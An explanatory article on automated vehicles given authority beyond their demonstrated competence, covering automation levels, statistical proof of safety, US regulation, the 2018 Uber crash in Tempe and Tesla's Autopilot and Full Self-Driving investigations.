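# Automated systems given authority beyond their demonstrated competence: driverless cars, security robots and how they are governed

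## How a machine's authority can exceed its competence

An automated system has more authority than competence when the people in charge let it do things that nobody has yet shown it can do reliably. Airlines and chemical plants have had this problem for decades. It reached public streets in the 2010s with cars that steer and brake for themselves. It has since appeared, on a much smaller scale, with four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, commonly called robot dogs, which some police departments and security firms now use.

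Authority here means what a system may do, or cause to be done, without a person approving each act. Demonstrated competence is what evidence shows the system can do reliably in stated conditions. A year of incident-free driving through dry suburbs in daylight is evidence of a car's competence only in those conditions. Someone who then sends the same car onto a motorway at night widens its authority without any new evidence of its competence.

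Different people usually decide how much authority a machine gets and how competent it is, and they rely on different evidence. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* recounts the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016. Brown's Tesla was on Autopilot when it ran at 74 mph into a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 minutes of a 40-minute journey. Tesla, which described the software as a public beta, had given Autopilot authority to steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Brown gave it more authority than that, presumably because it had worked well on earlier trips. No regulator had to confirm beforehand that the system could recognise a truck broadside across the road. The federal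 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, determined from the car's data that the system had not detected the truck, but in September 2017, sixteen months after the crash, its investigators still could not say why.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

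| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and remains responsible |
| 3 | Drives, in its permitted conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system signals |
| 4 | Drives, in its permitted conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Need not be there |
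| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Need not be there |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Autopilot was below it. Systems at Level 3 and above, called automated driving systems, do the whole driving task in their permitted conditions without needing a person to watch.

A level of driving automation describes how the designer has divided the work between machine and person, not how well the vehicle drives. A Level 4 shuttle may well drive worse than a Level 2 saloon with an attentive driver. The labels are also sometimes wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, notes that companies reporting crashes under its earlier rules filed some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

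The "permitted conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a maker intends its driving system to work. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to mapped streets in one city, below a certain speed, and never in snow. The company tests the car in this domain and then confines it there, which is meant to keep the car's authority within its competence. But the company usually sets the boundary itself, using terms such as city limits and rainfall. Within that boundary, the car can still encounter a burst water main or a fire engine parked across two lanes.

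### Four ways the gap opens

A machine's authority most plainly exceeds its competence when it meets conditions in which nobody has tested it. Engineers call the rarer ones edge cases, and Issues in Science and Technology gives examples such as a confused driver coming the wrong way up a freeway, a landslide, a street entertainer and an attempted carjacking. Each is improbable on any one trip, but a large fleet will encounter most of them eventually. There are also gaps in testing for common situations, such as the emergency scenes that are a daily part of city driving. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA, in a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

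A system can also fail in conditions that suit it, by misclassifying what its sensors pick up. Brown died on a clear, dry afternoon, and the software did not distinguish the truck from the sky behind it. NHTSA's letter listed flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones among the things that driverless cars had failed to recognise or respond to. This kind of failure is awkward because a system that has not registered an obstacle does not slow down for it or sound an alarm, so the person who could have stepped in gets no warning.

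Users may also trust a system more than its maker says they should. Tesla's statements after the 2016 crash stressed that the driver was always in control. Five months later its chief executive, Elon Musk, described a new version of the same model as having "full self-driving hardware". A driver might understandably have given the second message more weight. Marketing is only part of the explanation, because people become less watchful when a machine usually gets it right, however it is advertised. This is called automation complacency, and it grows stronger as the machine gets better. Brown's car prompted him repeatedly, and he touched the wheel eight times in response, at intervals of up to six minutes.

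The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when something goes badly wrong. People are poor at monitoring, and they get worse at taking over the less they practise it. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argues that lawmakers repeat the mistake. In five case studies, from railway safety to automated phone calls, she finds that policymakers responded to a problem with automation by simply putting a human into the loop or taking one out, and ended up with less protection for the value they set out to defend.

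This bears on the fourth way, in which a human backup exists but cannot act in time. At 74 mph, a car covers about 108 feet a second. A driver who needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and move a foot travels more than 200 feet before braking. NHTSA makes some allowance for this delay when it collects crash reports. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counts a crash as involving the system if the system was on at any moment in the preceding 30 seconds. The agency justifies that window as covering the time a handover takes and people's confusion about whether they or the machine is driving.

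When a car has no driver, someone else has to serve as the backup. That may be a remote assistant, who responds to the vehicle's requests for help or suggests a path, or it may be whoever is standing nearby. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that emergency crews do not bring extra people along to drive a stalled robotaxi out of the way (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).

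### Who takes the blame

The person nominally in charge of an automated system may be blamed for harm even if they had too little control over the system to realistically prevent it. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that buckles to protect the rest. The safety driver whom Arizona prosecuted after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 is an obvious candidate.

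Some philosophers worry about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people cannot fairly answer for what they could not control, and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully foresee what a learning machine will do. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes Robert Sparrow's version of the argument, which concerns autonomous weapons. The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon does, the commander's orders do not fully determine it, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

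Nyholm thinks there is much less room than it seems for a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no one is answerable for it. He points out that unpredictability alone excuses no one. Someone who knowingly switches on a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is still responsible for the damage. The gap could open only if the machine were acting on its own in some strong sense, and he denies that present-day cars and military robots do, since people start them, supervise them and can stop them. He would treat the people and the machine as collaborators, with the machine working under human authority, and look for responsibility among the people who hold that authority.

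Nyholm's own two examples show how much room for dispute this leaves. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View in February 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility. After Brown's death, Tesla held the customer responsible. Both companies promised technical improvements, so each was plainly managing its machines in Nyholm's sense. His reply works well against a company that monitors a fleet and rewrites its software, but less well when the supervisor is one driver whose attention drifted twenty minutes ago. Calling that driver the senior partner in a collaboration comes close to creating a moral crumple zone.

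### The arithmetic of proof

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock used statistics to work out how much driving it would take to show that an automated car is at least as safe as a human driver.

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate of fatal crashes were *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to keep driving until that chance has fallen to 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives:

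miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

The benchmark for American drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the benchmark rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

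One fatal crash during testing raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles at the same confidence level. Meeting that requirement would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are modestly better takes far more driving, and the upper end of Kalra and Paddock's range is hundreds of billions of miles. Ten million miles without a death is weak evidence, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would achieve it about nine times in ten. The RAND report concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries.

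One objection is that deaths are the wrong thing to count. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that crashes are far more frequent than deaths and that automated cars will still have seat belts and airbags. Reading from RAND's graph, he put the distance needed to match the human crash rate at about 1 million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Crash counts are the more useful evidence for many purposes, but they can stand in for deaths only if the same share of crashes is fatal. Automated cars might crash less often than human drivers but have a larger share of severe crashes, and seat belts don't protect pedestrians.

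The calculation rests on several assumptions that rarely hold for a real fleet:

- The rate stays constant over the whole distance, and one fatal crash has no bearing on the next. It also treats deaths and fatal crashes as the same count, although one crash can kill several people.
- The test miles resemble the miles behind the human benchmark. The 1.09 figure averages over drunk drivers, old cars, country roads and bad weather, so a fleet that keeps to city streets in a mild climate is facing a different exam.
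- The car that finishes the test is the car that started it.

The last of these is the most troublesome, because companies revise their software all the time. Strictly, the count of miles should restart with each update, since the earlier miles are evidence about an earlier version of the software. Nobody applies the rule that strictly, and most updates probably do make the cars better. But counting the old miles assumes that the update broke nothing, which those miles cannot establish.

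A new kind of road also weakens the evidence from a fleet's safety record. Suppose a fleet has driven its 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them on motorways. For those 2.75 million miles, the same formula can rule out only a death rate above about 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. The cars may be excellent on motorways, but the record gives almost no grounds for saying so. A company that opens motorways to the whole fleet because of the headline figure has extended the cars' authority well past their demonstrated competence.

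### Who does what in the United States

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic law. An automated driving system is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so it falls under both levels of government, but neither has had settled responsibility for judging how well it drives.

NHTSA writes the federal safety standards, and manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet them. The standards cover equipment rather than driving ability. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under a June 2026 proposal, NHTSA would measure a driverless car's stopping distance from the moment the system transmits the braking command. The test would not measure whether the system notices a child in the road and sends the command at all.

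NHTSA plans to close this gap. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and Stillman reports that officials want the requirements finished before President Trump's current term ends. The work is still at an early stage. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium, announced in July, that will gather data for the first performance standards. A month earlier, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

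NHTSA can attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from existing standards. In July 2026 it exempted the robotaxi maker Zoox from parts of eight standards, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, according to Mondaq. Under the terms, NHTSA may issue operating authorisations that widen as the technology matures. This is at least an attempt to match authority to competence, but its success will depend largely on what evidence the agency requires before widening an authorisation.

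NHTSA's older and stronger power concerns defects. It can investigate a vehicle already on the road and compel a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. For automated driving its main source of leads is the Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. Under it, named companies must report certain crashes on public roads. The version now in force is the third amendment, which the agency issued in April 2025, and Department of Transportation papers give its effective date as 16 June 2025. In outline:

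- For driver assistance and automated driving systems alike, a company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.
- For automated driving systems the five-day rule also covers any crash after which a vehicle needs towing. NHTSA justifies the extra duty by these systems' "more extensive control authority".
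- Lesser crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car did the striking.

The order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,600 filings a year, including updates. In May 2026 the agency announced that it was seeking White House approval to collect the reports for three more years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the state licensing agencies, supported the extension in a draft comment, calling the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

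NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison, although investigators can ask for mileage later, case by case. The public therefore gets crash counts without the mileage needed to turn them into rates, and nobody can do Kalra and Paddock's calculation on the order's data alone. The agency also rejected requests to collect near misses and to have the reports independently verified, citing burden and delay. The order applies only to motor vehicles, so it doesn't cover a police robot dog that knocks someone over. This is one reason the public record on security robots is much thinner than the record on cars.

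The NTSB investigates accidents, establishes their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. Its work is valuable because it looks beyond who broke the rules. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver for the Brown crash, and NHTSA concluded that Brown was also at fault because he could have seen the truck if he had been looking. The NTSB examined how Brown and the car had been sharing the driving.

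The states decide whether a driverless car may operate on their roads, and they enforce traffic law once it does. Zoox has a federal exemption but still needs state permission before it can open for business. Hunton notes that California, whose permits were central to the Cruise affair of 2023, requires several. A state can therefore refuse a car that the federal government has allowed, but on 22 July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with power to override state laws.

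## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to watch the road and take over if the system went wrong. Uber's software was unfinished and the company expected it to make mistakes, so the case for letting it drive through a city at 45 mph after dark depended on Vasquez catching them.

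The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. Investigators had access to the car's logs and video of Vasquez.

### The last six seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and had just left the median. The car was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in a little over two seconds on that road surface. According to the NTSB, the software classified her from then on as follows.

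| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
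| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but until the last second and a half before the crash, the software always predicted that she would either stand still or move along the road beside the car.

The software predicted an object's path from the typical goal for that kind of object and from its tracking history, a record of its recent positions. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably continue along the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Two sightings a second apart would have shown Herzberg moving from left to right, but the software kept discarding the earlier one. It also had no goal for unknown objects, so it could only predict that they would stay where they were.

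The software also did not assign a goal to pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing. If it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might have detected from her movement that she was crossing, but that depended on the same tracking history.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. This gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and gave the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the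 collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay probably made less difference than it seems to. If braking increases at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. If the car had started braking immediately, it would have slowed by about 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, before reaching Herzberg. The four seconds before that mattered more, because for most of that time fairly ordinary braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

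Each of these choices had some justification. Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because a false alarm could send the car into a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. In the previous eighteen months, other vehicles had run into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times. The NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms, but they gave Uber a reason to be wary of sudden stops. Discarding the history was presumably also a precaution, since a record of where a "vehicle" has been may mislead once the object turns out to be something else. Most people beside a road do not step into it, so a car that braked for all of them would make little progress.

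Together, these choices left the car almost no chance to brake in time. Discarding the tracking history mattered so much because the software had no other way to predict that someone would cross the road. Because its predictions were wrong, the software detected the emergency too late for the permitted braking to prevent a crash. Uber had left it to the driver to respond in that situation.

Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its instructors used motorised dummies to teach safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. The company's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. That is about a five-hundredth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated driverless cars would need to cover to show that they match the human death rate.

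### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

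Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system running, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, got a similar result on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

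The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority. It had also ended action suppression, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and added mid-block crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

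### One safety driver instead of two

About six seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on which drivers log events, but the tablet recorded no activity at the time. According to a streaming service's records, a television show was playing on her account from 9.16 p.m. until 9.59 p.m., a minute after the crash. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, one lap earlier.

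The backup driver told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The sight lines suggest otherwise. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the figure is generous. The NTSB took into account that drivers coming round a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane, and still concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

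The NTSB attributed Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Complacency is a problem for any test programme that relies on safety drivers, because the programme aims to make failures rarer, and drivers become less vigilant as it succeeds.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, kept two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019). The second person could also watch the road and see what the driver was doing. Vasquez probably would not have watched a television show for 40 minutes beside a colleague. She began her training in the note-taker's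 seat, and Uber switched her to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

Uber could also have monitored Vasquez through the camera that each car pointed at its driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible breach. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber's rules made this a sacking offence, but it dismissed only nine of them and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's footage, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

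Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift at the wheel. These are sensible ways to keep a paid monitor alert, but they rely on an employer's power over its staff, which a carmaker does not have over customers who monitor their own cars.

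### Who allowed the test

Uber itself had largely decided how much authority to give the car. It broke no federal standard by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because no standard required a car to have it. Arizona's governor had permitted testing by executive order in 2015. Companies did not have to apply, but someone, inside the car or elsewhere, had to be able to direct it if necessary.

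A second order, which the governor signed 17 days before the crash, also required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to reach a safe stop if the system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit anything, so Uber did not. Arizona treated the presence of a safety driver as sufficient, without asking how the company trained or supervised her. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, argues that a safety driver satisfies a legal fiction that the car has a driver but is unlikely to be a dependable backup.

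Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Its policy called for a drug test after a crash, but nobody tested Vasquez after this one. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or tiredness had affected her, but cited the missing test as evidence that Uber applied its own rules loosely. SAE International had already published guidelines on training and overseeing test drivers in March 2015.

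The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to address their complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had also been complacent as a company, and had dropped the second person from the car because everything was going so well.

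### What the NTSB recommended

The board made six recommendations:

- NHTSA should require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, a report on its own approach to safety.
- NHTSA should evaluate those reports and decide whether the safeguards are adequate, including the monitoring of safety drivers.
- Arizona should require an application that sets out how the developer will manage the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers.
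- Arizona should have a group of experts review each application before it grants a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should tell the other states about the crash and urge them to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

Only the last of these was clearly under way when the NTSB published its report in late 2019, and Uber did not expect to finish the work until 2024. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but had not changed its requirements, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had. Pennsylvania had acted before the NTSB asked, issuing guidance in July 2018 that calls for a second person in the car, or extra training for a lone driver, in tests above 25 mph. Officials there told investigators that the crash had shaped the guidance. Compliance was voluntary, but all six companies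 testing in the state had applied for permits.

Self-assessments were also voluntary, and by then 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB by letter in March. The NTSB had wanted a regulator to examine the safety plan beforehand, but NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 instead required crashes to be reported after they happened. AV STEP, the evaluation programme that NHTSA withdrew in June 2026, would have been closer to what the NTSB wanted, but it too was voluntary.

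### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Shepardson (2023) reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

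Elish (2019) discussed the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* before anyone was charged. She argues that a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator, and is most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. In the days after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the backup driver. The NTSB published its first account of the software's failures two months later.

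Much of the case fits her argument. Vasquez did not write the software, set the braking limits, switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or decide that one operator in the car was enough, and the people who did were never prosecuted.

Elish's account fits the Tempe crash less well when it comes to control. Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the instruments misled the operators about the level of cooling water. The Air France pilots had about four minutes to make sense of many alarms, some of which sounded when the pilots acted correctly. Vasquez, however, could see the road through the windscreen and could have taken control at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel.

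The best reply to Elish is that Vasquez had accepted a specific duty and neglected it. Uber had trained her for three weeks to watch the road, with her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and had told her phones were forbidden. A lifeguard who watches television shares the blame for a drowning, even if the pool is badly designed and the owner should have hired two lifeguards. It is not reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, which is the question raised in the law journal, but the NTSB's two to four seconds would probably have been enough for someone who was watching.

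The operator's duty also does not depend on how the car is classified, since Uber's instructions to keep watching were the same whatever its level. The law journal classifies it as SAE Level 3, Chesterman as Level 2 in theory, and the NTSB as intended to be Level 4.

Complacency only partly excuses the safety operator. Streaming a television show is different from letting attention wander, and according to the streaming records, her show began about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The automation had not yet had a chance to make her complacent that evening, though 73 earlier runs may well have done so.

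Elish's argument therefore seems mostly wrong about Vasquez, who had real control and deserved some blame, but largely right about where the rest of the blame went. The NTSB publicly criticised Uber, and the company closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

How harshly to judge Vasquez depends partly on whether other safety drivers also looked away from the road. If hardly any did, she was unusually careless, but if most of them regularly did, Uber had created a job that people cannot do and it was unfair to single her out. Uber caught 18 drivers using their phones, but it checked too rarely for anyone to know how common looking away was.

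## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's customers watch the road in case the software goes wrong, which is the job Uber trained and paid Rafaela Vasquez to do, but they do it without training.

Tesla has sold two driver assistance systems. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also follows a route, makes turns, changes lanes and parks. Tesla released FSD as a beta and now sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for $99 a month in the US. Both systems are SAE Level 2, so neither has formal authority to drive unwatched, but in practice each driver decides how closely to watch.

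### How drivers come to trust the system too much

The names of Tesla's systems encourage drivers to trust them. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA objected that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers use words such as "assist" and "team". The name "Full Self-Driving" implies even more automation.

Tesla's marketing often goes further than the names. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), a letter from NHTSA to the company, quotes 15 examples. Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print that the driver must supervise. Elon Musk shared a video of a driver who makes espresso, moves his seat back out of reach of the wheel and remarks that he could probably take a nap. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions".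 In December 2025, an owner asked whether he could text while using it. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* points out that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state.

Experience probably persuades drivers more than any of this. By Tesla's count, its cars travel about 6 million miles on FSD between crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would average one such crash every 500 years. Owners have to correct the software much more often than that, but if corrections are rare, they can't tell from a run of good trips whether the car still needs watching. Tesla began releasing version 15 in November 2026. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, claimed that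 it was 25 times safer than version 14 but said the difference was hard to notice on any single drive.

Autopilot's controls also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA found that the steering resisted when a driver tried to adjust it, and that Autosteer then switched off. In the rival cars it tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself.

How much the names contribute is unclear. NHTSA's analysis cites no experiment on them, and a driver who has owned the car for a year has much better evidence of what the system can do than its name. The names probably matter most early on, when drivers have little other evidence.

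### How Tesla checks that drivers are watching

Autopilot originally monitored drivers' attention by detecting force from their hands on the steering wheel. Owners of older Teslas could fool it by jamming an orange or a ball into the wheel, according to InsideEVs. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, Tesla added a "strike out" rule, under which a driver who ignored the alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. NHTSA mentioned the change when it closed its inquiry into that crash without identifying a defect trend. The rule gave drivers more reason to heed the alerts, but the system still counted a hand on the wheel as attention, wherever the driver was looking.

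Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. This is a much better measure of attention. However, according to Tesla's manual, cited by Digital Trends, camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or a hat or sunglasses hide the eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway, with two children in the car.

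NBC News found dozens of videos of Tesla drivers who seemed to be sleeping, and Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about them. According to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese account of the letter, he objected to a message that some Teslas display when they detect drowsiness. The message tells the driver to stay focused while using FSD, and he thought a tired driver might read it as advice to switch FSD on.

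Version 15 changes driver monitoring in two ways, according to the release notes printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The camera will work more often with hats and sunglasses, which should help. Monitoring will also be less strict in the "higher speed driver profiles", which is hard to justify on safety grounds because a faster car travels farther for each second that its driver looks away.

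### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22-002), its more intensive stage of investigation. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

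NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document closing the investigation, explains why the agency set aside 489 of the crashes. In some, the data were too limited, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off. Others, including 75 crashes involving the FSD beta, were outside the scope of the investigation. The agency sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
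| --- | --- |
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car drifted off the road | 111 |

All 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died, were among the frontal collisions. For 109 of the frontal collisions, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes for which the agency could check braking, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

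In March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child who had just got off a school bus. That July, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y ran into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing its path, much as Brown's car had done seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have prevented the Warrenton crash, and could have avoided hitting the child or at least reduced the harm.

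NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. This weakens the defence that the drivers ignored the rules, because they had passed the car's only test of attention. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak attention checks with such a permissive system. It described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

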